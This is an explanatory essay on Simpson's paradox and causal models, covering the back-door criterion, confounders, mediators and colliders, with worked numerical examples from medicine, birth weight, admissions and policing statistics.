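# Simpson's paradox and the absence of a privileged level of abstraction in causal models

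## What are Simpson's paradox, causal models and coarse-graining?

Simpson's paradox occurs when an association between two variables reverses or disappears once a population is divided into groups. For example, a medical treatment can look useless among all patients but useful among the men and among the women separately. Such cases suggest that more detailed descriptions correct less detailed ones, and so that we should trust the most detailed description available. Whether we should is a question about how much detail a good causal model should include. Causal models are networks of variables, arrows and probabilities that scientists use to represent what causes what.

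The standard example comes from a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward H. Simpson. Of the 52 patients in it, 40 received a treatment and 12, the control group, did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives the numbers of successes as follows.

| | All patients | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Control | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

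A doctor who looks only at the first column has no reason to prescribe the treatment, but a doctor who knows the patient's sex does, whether the patient is a man or a woman. Since every patient in the table is one or the other, it seems that the first doctor could have prescribed the treatment without asking.

### The arithmetic of a reversal

Write S for success, T for treatment, M for being a man, and ¬ for "not". The law of total probability, which builds the probability of an event from its probabilities in separate cases, gives the two overall success rates:

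p(S|T) = p(S|T,M) · p(M|T) + p(S|T,¬M) · p(¬M|T) = 8/13 · 13/40 + 12/27 · 27/40 = 0.50

p(S|¬T) = p(S|¬T,M) · p(M|¬T) + p(S|¬T,¬M) · p(¬M|¬T) = 4/7 · 7/12 + 2/5 · 5/12 = 0.50

Each overall recovery rate is a weighted average of the rates for men and women, and the weights differ between the treated and control groups. Men are about a third of the treated patients (13 of 40) but more than half of the controls (7 of 12). Men also recover more often than women, with or without the treatment, and even the untreated men recovered more often than the treated women. The larger share of men therefore raises the control group's overall rate, and in Simpson's numbers this exactly cancels the benefit of the treatment.

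It follows that no reversal can occur if group and treatment are uncorrelated. Suppose that men make up the same share w of the treated and of the untreated patients. Then the overall difference between treatment and control is

w · [p(S|T,M) − p(S|¬T,M)] + (1 − w) · [p(S|T,¬M) − p(S|¬T,¬M)]

If both brackets are positive, so is the sum. A large trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment nearly meets this condition.

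A reversal also depends on the success rates for men and women. Each overall rate is a weighted average of those two rates, so it had to fall between 44% and 62% for treated patients and between 40% and 57% for controls. These ranges overlap, so a tie or a reversal was possible. If the lower treated rate had been above the higher control rate, treated patients would have had the higher overall rate whatever the mix of men and women in each group.

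In Simpson's table the association vanishes, but in a drug trial constructed by Malinas (2001) in *Simpson's Paradox*, it reverses. Overall, 105 of 195 treated patients recover (54%), compared with 40 of 90 untreated patients (44%). Among men, 27% recover with the drug and 33% without it, and among women, 64% and 67%. The drug appears to help overall because most of the treated patients are women, who recover more often than men with or without it.

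Real populations show the same pattern. In a 1934 logic textbook, the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used death rates from New York and Richmond, Virginia. Malinas and Bigelow reproduce the figures in *Notes to Simpson's Paradox*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Simpson's Paradox* identifies them as deaths from tuberculosis in 1910. Among white residents, 179 per 100,000 died in New York and 162 in Richmond; among Black residents, 560 per 100,000 died in New York and 332 in Richmond. Richmond had the lower rate in both groups but the higher rate overall, about 224 against about 186 in New York. This happened because Black residents, who had a much higher death rate than white residents in both cities, were 37% of Richmond's population but only 2% of New York's.

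The pattern is usually called association reversal. Every subgroup shows an association that is absent or reversed in the whole population. An association can also appear in the whole population but in none of the subgroups. For example, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake with a headache, but not when compared with people who drank the same amount the night before. Dong, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Simpson’s Paradox Beyond Confounding*, cover all these cases with one definition, in which the association between two variables reverses, disappears or emerges after conditioning on a third. Conditioning on a variable means looking separately at the cases with each of its values.

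Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put the chance of a reversal in a randomly generated table at no more than about 3%. That is only mildly reassuring, since a researcher can usually divide the same people in many ways. Malinas divides the imaginary drug trial again, this time by age, without changing the totals. Among patients under 50, the recovery rates are 57% with the drug and 33% without it, and among older patients they are 53% and 50%. The division by age therefore favours the drug, while the division by gender counts against it. Both are more detailed than the undivided table, so advice to prefer the more detailed data does not settle which division to use.

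### From tables to causes

Statisticians knew of Simpson's paradox long before they could explain what was wrong with it. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces it to Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, who, like Simpson later, described associations that disappear. Cohen and Nagel were the first to note that an association can reverse, and Colin Blyth called the phenomenon a "paradox" in 1972.

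Simpson's own paper also showed that the same numbers can call for different readings. Simpson wrote that one could hardly reject a medical treatment as worthless when it helps both men and women, so in that example the data separated by sex give the sensible answer. But when the same numbers were counts of playing cards, Simpson held that the combined table "provides what we would call the sensible answer". *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a historical study, suggests that this is perhaps the real Simpson's paradox, since the correct reading of the table changes with its labels. Pearl points out that the word "causal" does not appear in Simpson's paper, but choosing the correct reading requires knowledge of what causes what, which the numbers alone do not provide.

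A causal model makes that knowledge explicit. It consists of variables, arrows that stand for direct causal influence, and the probabilities or equations that go with the arrows. The variables and arrows alone form a causal graph. In the usual kind of graph the arrows never form a loop, so no variable is its own cause. For Simpson's patients, a plausible graph has three arrows: Gender → Treatment, Gender → Success, and Treatment → Success. Pearl describes such a graph as a blueprint for a process that produces data. Chance first determines the patient's gender. The patient then gets the treatment or not, with a probability that depends on gender, and finally recovers or not, with a probability that depends on gender and treatment.

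An intervention, written do(X), changes this process by setting the variable X from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. In the graph, this removes every arrow that leads into X. If an experimenter assigns the treatment by coin toss, for example, the arrow from Gender to Treatment is removed and the other two remain. On the account of causation that Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed, C is a cause of E if some intervention on C would change the value or probability of E.

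With this notation one can separate two quantities that ordinary speech runs together. The probability p(S|T) is the success rate among people who in fact took the treatment. The probability p(S|do(T)) is the success rate there would be if somebody gave the treatment to everyone. In the first, the proportion of men is whatever it happens to be among the treated, 13 in 40. In the second it is the proportion in the whole population, 20 in 52, because giving people a drug does not change their gender. Simpson's numbers then yield

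p(S|do(T)) = 8/13 · 20/52 + 12/27 · 32/52 ≈ 0.51

p(S|do(¬T)) = 4/7 · 20/52 + 2/5 · 32/52 ≈ 0.47

The observed success rates are tied at 50%, but under intervention the treatment would have an advantage of a little over four percentage points. The doctor who does not know the patient's gender should therefore prescribe it. This calculation assumes that the graph is right, that Gender is the only common cause of Treatment and Success, and that the frequencies in the table are the true probabilities. In a real trial, five untreated women would be far too few to justify the last assumption.

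Gender is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the supposed cause and the effect. In the headache example, the confounder is heavy drinking, which leads people both to sleep in their clothes and to wake with a headache.

A mediator is a variable through which the cause acts on the effect. If a drug lowers the risk of heart disease only by releasing a chemical into the blood, the chemical is a mediator. Among patients with the same level of the chemical, the drug will seem to do nothing, even though it lowers their risk. Statistics alone are not enough to distinguish a mediator from a confounder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the graphs C → Z → E and C ← Z → E imply the same pattern of associations, in which C and E are associated overall but independent conditional on Z.

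A collider, by contrast, is a common effect of two variables, and conditioning on it can create an association between unrelated causes. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently and a witness reports at least one tail. If the first coin is heads, the second must be tails, but if the first is tails, the second is equally likely to be heads or tails. The third variable in Simpson's card example, paint on the cards, was also a collider, which is why the combined table gave the sensible answer there. Which variables one should condition on therefore depends on the arrows in the causal graph, and Pearl later stated the general rule.

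The advantage of four percentage points is an average effect, meaning the mean effect of the intervention across a population. Simpson's male and female patients benefit almost equally, so the average is close to the effect for each sex. In other cases, the average can differ greatly from the effect on any individual. Suppose a treatment raises the risk of heart disease by 20 percentage points in people who were born prematurely and does not change anyone else's risk. If one person in ten was born prematurely, the average effect is an increase of 2 points, although no individual's risk rises by 2 points. Simpson's paradox also requires the group to be correlated with the treatment, so uneven effects alone do not produce it.

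### Two ways of being finer

The grain of a model is the amount of detail in its variables. A model can be made finer by adding a variable, such as Gender in a model that had only Treatment and Success. It can also be made finer by dividing the values of an existing variable, such as by replacing the value "treated" with a list of doses. Coarse-graining removes detail by leaving out variables or merging values.

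Merging a variable's values produces a coarser variable that is a function of the original. For example, a patient's dose determines whether they were treated, but one can't work out the dose from the fact that they were treated. The dose is the micro-variable, and treated-or-not is the macro-variable. Gender and Treatment are not related in this way, since neither determines the other. One could combine them into a single variable with values such as "treated man" and "treated woman", and so present the addition of Gender as a division of Treatment. This would not change the causal situation, because a doctor can choose a patient's dose but not the patient's gender.

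That difference affects what counts as an intervention. Adding Gender to the model changes the evidence about what the treatment does but leaves it clear what giving the treatment involves, whereas dividing Treatment into doses makes this unclear. Giving the treatment always means giving some dose of it. If a small dose cures and a large one harms, do(T) has no definite result until someone specifies the dose, unless the macro-variable meets certain formal conditions.

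Simpson's paradox concerns adding variables to a model, whereas much of the philosophical debate about levels concerns merging the values of variables. Philosophers in that debate disagree about whether temperature is a cause in its own right or only the motions of molecules are, and whether a person's decision explains an action better or worse than their brain state does. Lessons from the paradox do not automatically apply to these questions. Omitting a confounder can make a coarse model wrong about a treatment's effect, but it does not follow that merging values makes a model wrong in the same way.

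In practice the two kinds of detail are often hard to separate. Kievit, Frankenhuis, Waldorp and Borsboom (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, observe that the paradox may arise when researchers draw inferences across explanatory levels, for instance from populations to subgroups or from subgroups to individuals. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from their work, people who drink more coffee score higher on an intelligence test, but each person, tested repeatedly, scores slightly lower after drinking more coffee. Education level, which is correlated with both coffee drinking and test scores in the example, accounts for the difference. Geographers have also found associations that reverse when they move from a smaller spatial scale to a larger one, which merges places. Scale is not itself a cause, but the encyclopedia suggests that it may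 stand in for variables that are.

According to the encyclopedia, philosophers do not need to find "a privileged background context" that reveals a cause's true effect, because populations differ in their make-up and average effects really do differ between them. This argument takes the variables as given. It does not settle which variables a causal model should contain or how finely it should divide them, so it leaves open whether there is a privileged level of detail, meaning one at which a model is right whatever its purpose. The philosopher David Danks argues that there is none, because the best description depends partly on one's goals.

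## When does dividing the data give the right causal answer?

Suppose a doctor wants to know how much a treatment changes the chance of recovery. Pearl argues that once this purpose is fixed, a causal graph determines whether to divide the data, and that the more detailed table is sometimes the wrong one to use.

### The back-door criterion

Pearl's rule depends on the paths between a treatment X and an outcome Y. A path is any chain of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. X affects Y through the paths whose arrows all point from X towards Y, such as X → Y or X → M → Y. A path that starts with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y, is a back-door path. Any association it carries is spurious, because X does not produce it.

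Conditioning on a variable can block a path or open one. A path through a confounder or a mediator carries association until one conditions on that variable. The path X → Z ← Y, where Z is a collider, carries no association until one conditions on Z or on an effect of Z.

The back-door criterion follows from this. A set of variables Z is enough to work out the effect of X on Y from observed data if

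1. no variable in Z is an effect of X, direct or indirect, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X.

If both conditions hold, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

p(Y|do(X)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> p(Y|X, Z = z) · p(Z = z)

The formula weights the success rate of the treated patients in each group by the group's share of the whole population, then adds up the results. If no back-door paths are open before the data are divided, Z can be empty. The formula then reduces to p(Y|do(X)) = p(Y|X), and the undivided table gives the right causal answer.

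Several sets of variables may satisfy the criterion. If Z affects the outcome but has no connection with the treatment, both the divided and the undivided table give the right average effect. Pearl notes that neither does if some back-door path stays open even after conditioning on Z, for example because nobody measured a second confounder.

The criterion requires less detail than an earlier philosophical account. In 1979 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright proposed that C causes E only if C raises the probability of E in every combination of E's other causes, excluding those that C brings about. This requires dividing the population very finely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that eliminating confounding only requires holding fixed the common causes and whatever else is needed to block the back-door paths.

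### Why reversals seem impossible

Pearl also proved a theorem that explains why the paradox surprises people. According to the causal sure-thing principle, an action that raises the probability of an event in every subpopulation must raise it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subpopulations. The proof is short. If the subpopulations have shares w<sub>i</sub> whether or not anyone acts, then

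p(E|do(C)) − p(E|do(¬C)) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> · [p(E|do(C), i) − p(E|do(¬C), i)]

and if every bracket is positive, so is the sum.

This condition only requires the treatment to leave the groups unchanged, so it is easier to meet than the one that rules out reversals in observed data, which requires the group and the treatment to be uncorrelated. A drug does not change anyone's gender, even if men and women take it at different rates, so no drug can help men, help women and harm people in general. Pearl concludes that people find Simpson's tables paradoxical because they read the observed success rates as effects of the treatment.

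The name comes from a principle in decision theory. According to the statistician Leonard Savage, someone who would prefer one option if an event occurred, and would also prefer it if the event did not occur, should prefer it without knowing which. Blyth offered Simpson's paradox as a counterexample in 1972. If treated patients do better than untreated ones in each of two hospitals but worse overall, someone who knows the hospital would rather bet on the recovery of a treated patient, but someone who doesn't should bet on an untreated one. Pearl replied in 2016, in comments on recent papers about the paradox, that Blyth's example violates the proviso about the sizes of the groups. Switching the bet from a treated to an untreated patient changes the probability that the patient comes from the better hospital, whereas treating a patient does not.

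### One table, two graphs

Suppose that gender affects both treatment and success in Simpson's table of 52 patients. The only back-door path is then Treatment ← Gender → Success. Gender is not an effect of the treatment, and conditioning on it blocks the path. The adjustment formula therefore applies, and it gives the treatment an advantage of about 4.4 percentage points, although the overall success rates are equal.

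The same numbers can also describe a case in which the doctor assigns the treatment at random and measures each patient's blood pressure afterwards. The 20 men in the table become 20 patients with normal blood pressure, and the 32 women become 32 with high blood pressure. The graph has arrows from Treatment to Blood pressure, from Blood pressure to Success, and from Treatment to Success. No arrow leads into Treatment, so there is no back-door path to block. Blood pressure is also an effect of the treatment, so it fails the first condition of the criterion. The undivided table therefore gives the right total effect (the effect along all causal paths together), which is zero.

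| Third variable | Its role | Table to use | Success if all are treated | Success if none are | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Confounder | Divided | 51.0% | 46.6% | +4.4 points |
| Blood pressure after treatment | Mediator | Undivided | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The treatment in the second story does two things that cancel out. Only 13 of the 40 treated patients have normal blood pressure, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated, so the treatment moves patients into the group that recovers less often. If the patients' blood pressure stayed as it would be without treatment, the treatment would add

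(8/13 − 4/7) · 7/12 + (12/27 − 2/5) · 5/12 ≈ 0.044

to the success rate. The change in blood pressure takes away

(8/13 − 12/27) · (7/12 − 13/40) ≈ 0.044

and the two amounts are exactly equal. (Splitting the effect in this way also requires that nothing else affects both blood pressure and recovery.) A doctor who relied on the divided table would prescribe a drug that does no good on average.

The data alone cannot show which of the two graphs is correct. In the first, chance determines gender, then treatment, then success, so the probability that a patient is a treated man who recovers is 20/52 · 13/20 · 8/13 = 8/52. In the second, treatment comes before blood pressure, and the corresponding probability is 40/52 · 13/40 · 8/13 = 8/52. The other cells of the table also match, and would still match with a million patients. Choosing between the graphs requires already knowing that drugs can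 change blood pressure but not gender.

In 1981 the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick published a pair of examples that use the same table of 80 cases. Overall, treatment succeeds in 50% of cases and control in 40%. But treatment does worse than control within each group, with success rates of 60% against 70% in one and 20% against 30% in the other. If the groups are men and women, the doctor should withhold the treatment. In the second example, "treatment" means planting a white variety instead of a black one, success means a high yield, and the groups are tall and short plants. Since the variety affects the plant's height, the farmer should use the overall rates and plant the white one.

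Christensen (2014), in *Comment*, reached the same advice from the rule that a prediction can use only the information available at the time of the choice. A doctor can know a patient's sex before prescribing, but a farmer cannot know how tall a plant will grow before sowing it. The rule is not enough when the doctor does not know the patient's sex, because the undivided table would then mislead. For a treatment assigned at random, Christensen would weight the results for men and women by their shares of the population. This is the adjustment formula again, which is correct here because treatment does not change those shares.

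In one real case, dividing test scores by students' grades makes it look as if students were getting worse when they were not. Between 1992 and 2002 the average verbal score on the SAT, the American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516. Yet it fell at every level of high-school grades, from 619 to 607 among A+ students, for example, and from 434 to 424 among C students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes these declines to grade inflation. As schools marked more generously, the best students at each level moved up to the next, which lowered the average of the group they left.

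### Total and direct effects

The blood-pressure story has the same structure as an older example that the philosopher Germund Hesslow gave in 1976. Birth control pills promote thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, through a chemical in the blood. But they also prevent pregnancy, which causes thrombosis too. Women who take the pill may therefore have more thrombosis than women who don't, both among those who are pregnant and among those who are not, but less in the population as a whole. If nothing confounds pill use and thrombosis, the undivided data show the pill's total effect, while conditioning on pregnancy leaves out the effect the pill has by preventing pregnancy.

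Sometimes an investigator wants to measure only the direct effect of a cause, leaving out its effect through other variables. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and about 35% of the women. Within most departments, however, there was no significant bias against women, and in a few, women were more likely to be admitted. Dong and colleagues draw a graph in which sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department, since some departments are harder to get into. Discrimination by admissions committees would be a direct effect, so testing for it requires comparing men and women within each department. Even this comparison could mislead if some unmeasured trait influenced both where people applied and whether they got in.

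The Berkeley graph and Hesslow's have the same shape, but the usual question about each calls for a different table. In a 2015 doctoral thesis, Memetea therefore objected that Pearl had not fully resolved the paradox, because the analysis does not determine whether to estimate the direct or the total effect. Pearl replied that building this into the model would require including the investigator's aims, the available alternatives and even the relevant laws, and was content to call the paradox resolved "modulo the ability of investigators to define their research problems". This seems reasonable for most research, but Pearl thereby concedes that the graph alone does not determine which effect to estimate. For example, a woman who will avoid pregnancy by some other method if she does not take the pill should care about its direct effect, whereas a woman with no alternative should care about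 the total effect.

### Conditioning on a common effect

Variables other than mediators can also make divided data misleading. In the low birth-weight paradox, babies whose mothers smoke die more often than other babies overall, but less often among babies of low birth weight. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* traces such findings to Yerushalmy, who about six decades ago found lower mortality among the preterm babies of smokers than among those of non-smokers. Similarly, the direct effect of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, on infant survival can look protective once researchers account for preterm birth.

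Smoking can appear to protect small babies, and the usual explanation is that birth weight is a collider. Smoking can make a baby small, but so can much more dangerous things, such as a birth defect. As an invented example, suppose that smokers have 10,000 babies and non-smokers have 10,000, and that 100 babies in each group have a serious defect that always makes them small. Of the other 9,900 in each group, 900 of the smokers' babies and 300 of the non-smokers' babies are small. Among babies with the defect, 22% die if the mother smokes and 20% if she does not. Among babies without it, 2% die if the mother smokes and 1% if she does not, whatever the baby's weight.

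| Deaths among | Mother smokes | Mother does not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| All babies | 220 of 10,000 (2.2%) | 119 of 10,000 (1.2%) |
| Babies of low birth weight | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 23 of 400 (5.8%) |
| Other babies | 180 of 9,000 (2.0%) | 96 of 9,600 (1.0%) |

Smoking harms every kind of baby in this example. But a quarter of the non-smokers' small babies have the defect, compared with a tenth of the smokers', so the two groups of small babies have very different risks. The association reverses only among the small babies, so this is not strictly an association reversal, though the divided data are misleading for a related reason. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, count the low birth-weight paradox among the problems on which formal causal methods have given new insight.

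Birth weight comes after smoking, so the blood pressure and birth weight examples might suggest that we should never condition on what happens after the treatment and always condition on what comes before it. Many statisticians have recommended conditioning on everything that comes before treatment. Paul Rosenbaum saw no objection to adjusting for any pre-treatment characteristic, and Donald Rubin has defended a similar view.

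Pearl and others objected with a graph known as the M-structure. It has two hidden causes, U and W, and a variable C that both of them affect. U also affects the treatment, and W also affects the outcome, which gives the back-door path

Treatment ← U → C ← W → Outcome

C is a collider, so this path carries no association unless we condition on C. Pearl adds that this is true whether C comes before or after the treatment, so we cannot decide whether to condition on C from the order of events without the graph.

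Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, give an example with numbers. U and W are two biased coins that land heads 60% and 40% of the time. People whose first coin lands heads get the treatment with a probability of 90%, and the others with a probability of 10%. If the second coin lands tails, the treatment raises the chance of the outcome from 10% to 90%, and if it lands heads, the treatment lowers it from 90% to 10%. The average effect is therefore 0.6 · 0.8 − 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points, and the undivided data give the same figure. C records whether the two coins differ. Where they differ, the outcome occurs in 86% of treated people and 74% of untreated people, and where they match, it occurs in 18% of both. Adjusting for C yields an effect of only 6 points. (Gorbach and colleagues print both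 effects with a minus sign, but their probabilities make both of them positive.)

How much this matters in practice is a separate question. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated the error for models in which every effect is linear and every variable has a variance of one. If the treatment has no effect and the hidden causes are independent, adjusting for C gives a false effect of

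−abcd / (1 − a²b²)

where a and b are the correlations of U with the treatment and with C, and c and d are the correlations of W with C and with the outcome. The numerator is a product of four fractions, so it is usually tiny. If all four correlations are 0.3, the false effect is about 0.008. Real cases also rarely fit the M-structure exactly. If the hidden causes are correlated with each other, both estimates are biased, and Ding and Miratrix show that adjusting for C often reduces the bias. With all the relevant correlations at 0.2, it removes more than a quarter of it.

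Adjusting for variables measured before treatment is thus sensible for someone who does not know the graph, because omitting a confounder usually biases the estimate more than adjusting for C in an M-structure does. But someone who knows that the graph is an M-structure should leave C out. For people with only partial knowledge of the graph, the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) suggests adjusting only for earlier variables that cause the treatment, the outcome or both, provided that conditioning can identify the effect at all.

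### Is the paradox about causes at all?

Some critics reject Pearl's view that the paradox is causal. The philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues illustrate their objection with two bags of marbles, and Dong and colleagues supply figures for the example.

| Red marbles | Bag 1 | Bag 2 | Both bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big marbles | 180 of 200 (90%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
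| Small marbles | 480 of 600 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |

Big marbles can be red more often than small ones in each of two bags, but less often when the bags are combined. This is surprising even though nobody thinks a marble's size causes its colour. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues asked university students whether an inequality that holds in each of two groups must also hold when the groups are combined. Only 12% correctly answered that it need not. The researchers conclude that the paradox rests on a mistake about ratios.

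Pearl distinguishes the reversal, which is plain arithmetic, from the paradox, which is people's lasting sense that the reversal is impossible. Students get used to other oddities of arithmetic after a few examples, but Simpson's paradox has puzzled experts for over a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the survey shows that people make a mistake, but not which one. They might be misapplying a rule about ratios or assuming a causal story in which no reversal could occur.

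Dong and colleagues accept that the marbles are a counterexample to Pearl's analysis but think the example has little practical importance. Three quarters of the marbles in the first bag are small, and three quarters of those in the second are big. If size had nothing to do with which bag a marble went into, a difference this large would occur less than once in a million times. If instead somebody sorted the marbles into the bags by size and colour, the bag would be a collider, and the example would have a causal explanation.

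The philosopher Branden Fitelson offers another non-causal explanation, arguing that people confuse two claims about evidence. The first is that, among women, treatment raises the chance of recovery. The second is that being a treated woman raises it, compared with being anyone else. In Simpson's table the first claim is true and the second is false, since 12 of the 27 treated women recovered, compared with 14 of the other 25 patients. Reversals are compatible with the first kind of claim but not the second, so people who confuse the two will think that reversals cannot happen.

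These are rival theories of why people are surprised, and only psychological experiments could decide between them. They hardly affect the choice between tables. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues themselves agree that deciding what to do about a reversal requires causal knowledge. The statisticians Keli Liu and Xiao-Li Meng go further, arguing that one can address the main issues without causality. They warn that conditioning on fewer variables is most likely to cause serious bias when the paradox appears. But as Pearl replied, conditioning on more variables makes the bias worse in Simpson's own playing-card example.

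The econometrician Aris Spanos argues that many textbook reversals come from bad statistical models. In one of his examples, a line fitted to data on income and education slopes down for the whole population but up for men and for women separately. Because men and women have different averages, fitting a single line to everyone violates the assumptions of the statistical method, and Spanos concludes that the line's slope is not a trustworthy association. On this view, only the separate slopes are sound findings, so the reversal is not a real conflict.

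Spanos is right that an investigator should check a statistical model before drawing causal conclusions from it, but this check does not replace the causal graph. Pearl points out that conditions such as linearity do not apply to a simple table of treatment, gender and recovery. They also could not explain why the correct reading changes when the label changes from "gender" to "blood pressure" but the numbers stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Spanos's standard would seem to rule out real differences in effects between groups.

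### Reversals without confounding

Dong and colleagues agree with Pearl that the paradox usually calls for a causal analysis, but they describe three sources of reversals other than confounding. The first is chance. In an example adapted from the philosopher Elliott Sober, selfish animals average more offspring than altruistic ones in each of two groups (4 to 3 in one and 2 to 1 in the other) but fewer overall (2.4 to 2.6), because most of the altruists are in the group where everyone has more offspring. If the groups were small when they separated, this could be an accident, with no causal link between an animal's character and its group. The back-door criterion would then allow either table, since it concerns probabilities rather than the accidents of one sample. In this sample, however, the divided table is clearly the better guide.

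A badly chosen variable can also produce a reversal. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main kinds, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. In invented data, people with high and low total cholesterol have the same rate of disease, 50%. At a given level of HDL, however, the rate is higher for those with high total cholesterol (62% versus 57% when HDL is low, and 44% versus 40% when it is high). HDL is part of total cholesterol, not a cause of it, so it is not a confounder. Dong and colleagues recommend replacing total cholesterol with its two components as causes. This advice is about which variables to use, whereas the back-door criterion applies only after the variables have been chosen.

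The third source is causal influence between the units of a study. Suppose researchers measure the heights of twenty American children and the mathematical knowledge of twenty Chinese children every year for six years, and pair the results in alphabetical order. In any one year the two measurements are unrelated, but over all six years they are strongly associated, because both groups are growing up. Dong and colleagues doubt that the year is a common cause, because they doubt that time causes anything. They think the problem is that the analysis treats a child's heights in different years as separate cases, although each height depends on the same child's height the year before. They would replace the variables Height and Math with separate height and math variables for each year.

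A related problem arises even when the third variable has no correlation with the treatment. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and medical researchers often compare treatments by the ratio of two odds. In an example from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, a treatment multiplies the odds of death by 6.0 among men and 3.9 among women, but by only 2.75 among all patients. Gender is not a confounder here, because the treated group has as many men and as many women as the untreated group. If one subtracts the risks instead, the treatment adds 30 percentage points to the risk of death for men, 20 for women and about 23 overall. Both overall figures are correct, but only the risk difference is a weighted average of the figures for men and women.

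These cases limit Pearl's claim to have resolved the paradox completely, since a graph is of little use if its variables are badly chosen or the sample is misleading. But they do not support a general preference for finer data. Given suitable variables, a known graph and a definite causal question, it is a matter of fact which variables one may condition on. In the pill, plant and M-structure examples, the right choice is to leave the data undivided.

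## Does the finest division of a population give the true answer?

If one division of the data can reverse an association, a further division can reverse it back. An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *Simpson's paradox and the tyranny of strata*, illustrates this with an imaginary farmer who keeps 25 sheep and 25 goats near Olympus. Zeus, who is bored, throws lightning bolts at them. Over a year the bolts hit 12 sheep and 13 goats, so Zeus seems to prefer goats as targets. (The numbers are small, but the essay invites anyone worried about chance to multiply them by a million.)

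The farmer then notices that some of the animals are dark and others light. Lightning hit 7 of the 11 dark sheep and 10 of the 16 dark goats, a slightly higher rate for sheep. It also hit 5 of the 14 light sheep and 3 of the 9 light goats, again a higher rate for sheep. Dividing the animals into striped and plain happens to give the same fractions, so sheep have the higher rate in both of those groups too. But when the farmer divides them by colour and stripes together, goats have the higher rate in all four groups.

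| Animals hit by lightning | Sheep | Goats |
|---|---|---|
| Dark and striped | 6 of 7 (86%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Dark and plain | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Light and striped | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Light and plain | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| All | 12 of 25 (48%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Pairs of the four groups add up to the coarser groups. The two dark rows total 7 of 11 sheep and 10 of 16 goats, and so do the two striped rows. The two light rows total 5 of 14 sheep and 3 of 9 goats, and so do the two plain rows.

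The second reversal has the same explanation as the first. Among dark animals, lightning hits the striped ones about three times as often as the plain ones, and a larger share of sheep than goats are striped (7 of 11, against 9 of 16). Among light animals, lightning hits the plain ones more often, and most of the sheep are plain while most of the goats are striped. So within each colour, the difference in pattern raises the strike rate for sheep.

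Weighting each group by its share of the 50 animals gives a single difference between sheep and goats for each division. The rate for sheep is 4 percentage points below the rate for goats in the undivided table, 1.7 points above it after division by colour, and 5.0 points below it after division by colour and stripes. The undivided table is therefore closer to the finest table than the table divided only by colour is.

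According to the essay, the association can keep reversing as the farmer adds features, unless the data have some special structure. Pearl agrees that additional factors can reverse any statistical relationship. For example, students who smoke might get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades again than nonsmokers of the same age and family income. Pearl has also drawn a causal graph with five extra variables in which the association can reverse each time an investigator conditions on one more of them. Conditioning on the first variable blocks a back-door path and gives the right causal answer. Adding the second, which is a collider, opens another path and makes the answer wrong. Adding the third corrects it, so an investigator who adds variables in this order does not get steadily closer to the truth.

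### Dividing by every feature

If the farmer divides the population by every feature, there may be nothing left to compare. The essay illustrates this with two imaginary airlines that never fly the same route under the same conditions. One flies mostly at midday on winter weekends and the other on weekday nights in summer. Their flights can be grouped by city, day, time or season, but not by all of these at once. A reader of the essay objected that this is only a shortage of data. Once both airlines had flown a million times in the same city, season and hour, the reader argued, we could see which was more punctual.

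However, the amount of data needed grows very quickly with the number of features. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups, so 20 features make 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, and 33 features make more groups than there are people alive. With 20 features, a study with 100 treated and 100 untreated people in every group would need about 210 million people.

More data also cannot help when a group contains no cases from one of the two sides being compared. If an airline never flies in winter, recording more of its flights will not show how punctual it is in snow. The list of features is not always finite either, since coats come in many shades and stripes vary in thickness and density. If the farmer describes the animals in enough detail, each one is in a group of its own, so no group contains both a sheep and a goat to compare.

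The same difficulty arises in American law. Before a court allows a fuller investigation of alleged racial discrimination by police, a defendant must show that officers treated "similarly situated" people of another race differently. *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police* (Weinberger 2023) discusses Neil and Winship's imaginary population of 100,000 Black and 100,000 white people. Police stop 10,000 Black and 5,000 white people, a ratio of 2 to 1. The population includes 15,000 Black and 10,000 white offenders, so the ratio of stops per offender is only 1.33 to 1. But if police only stop people in public spaces, which 40,000 Black and 20,000 white people use, they stop a quarter of the people of each race who use those spaces, and the disparity disappears.

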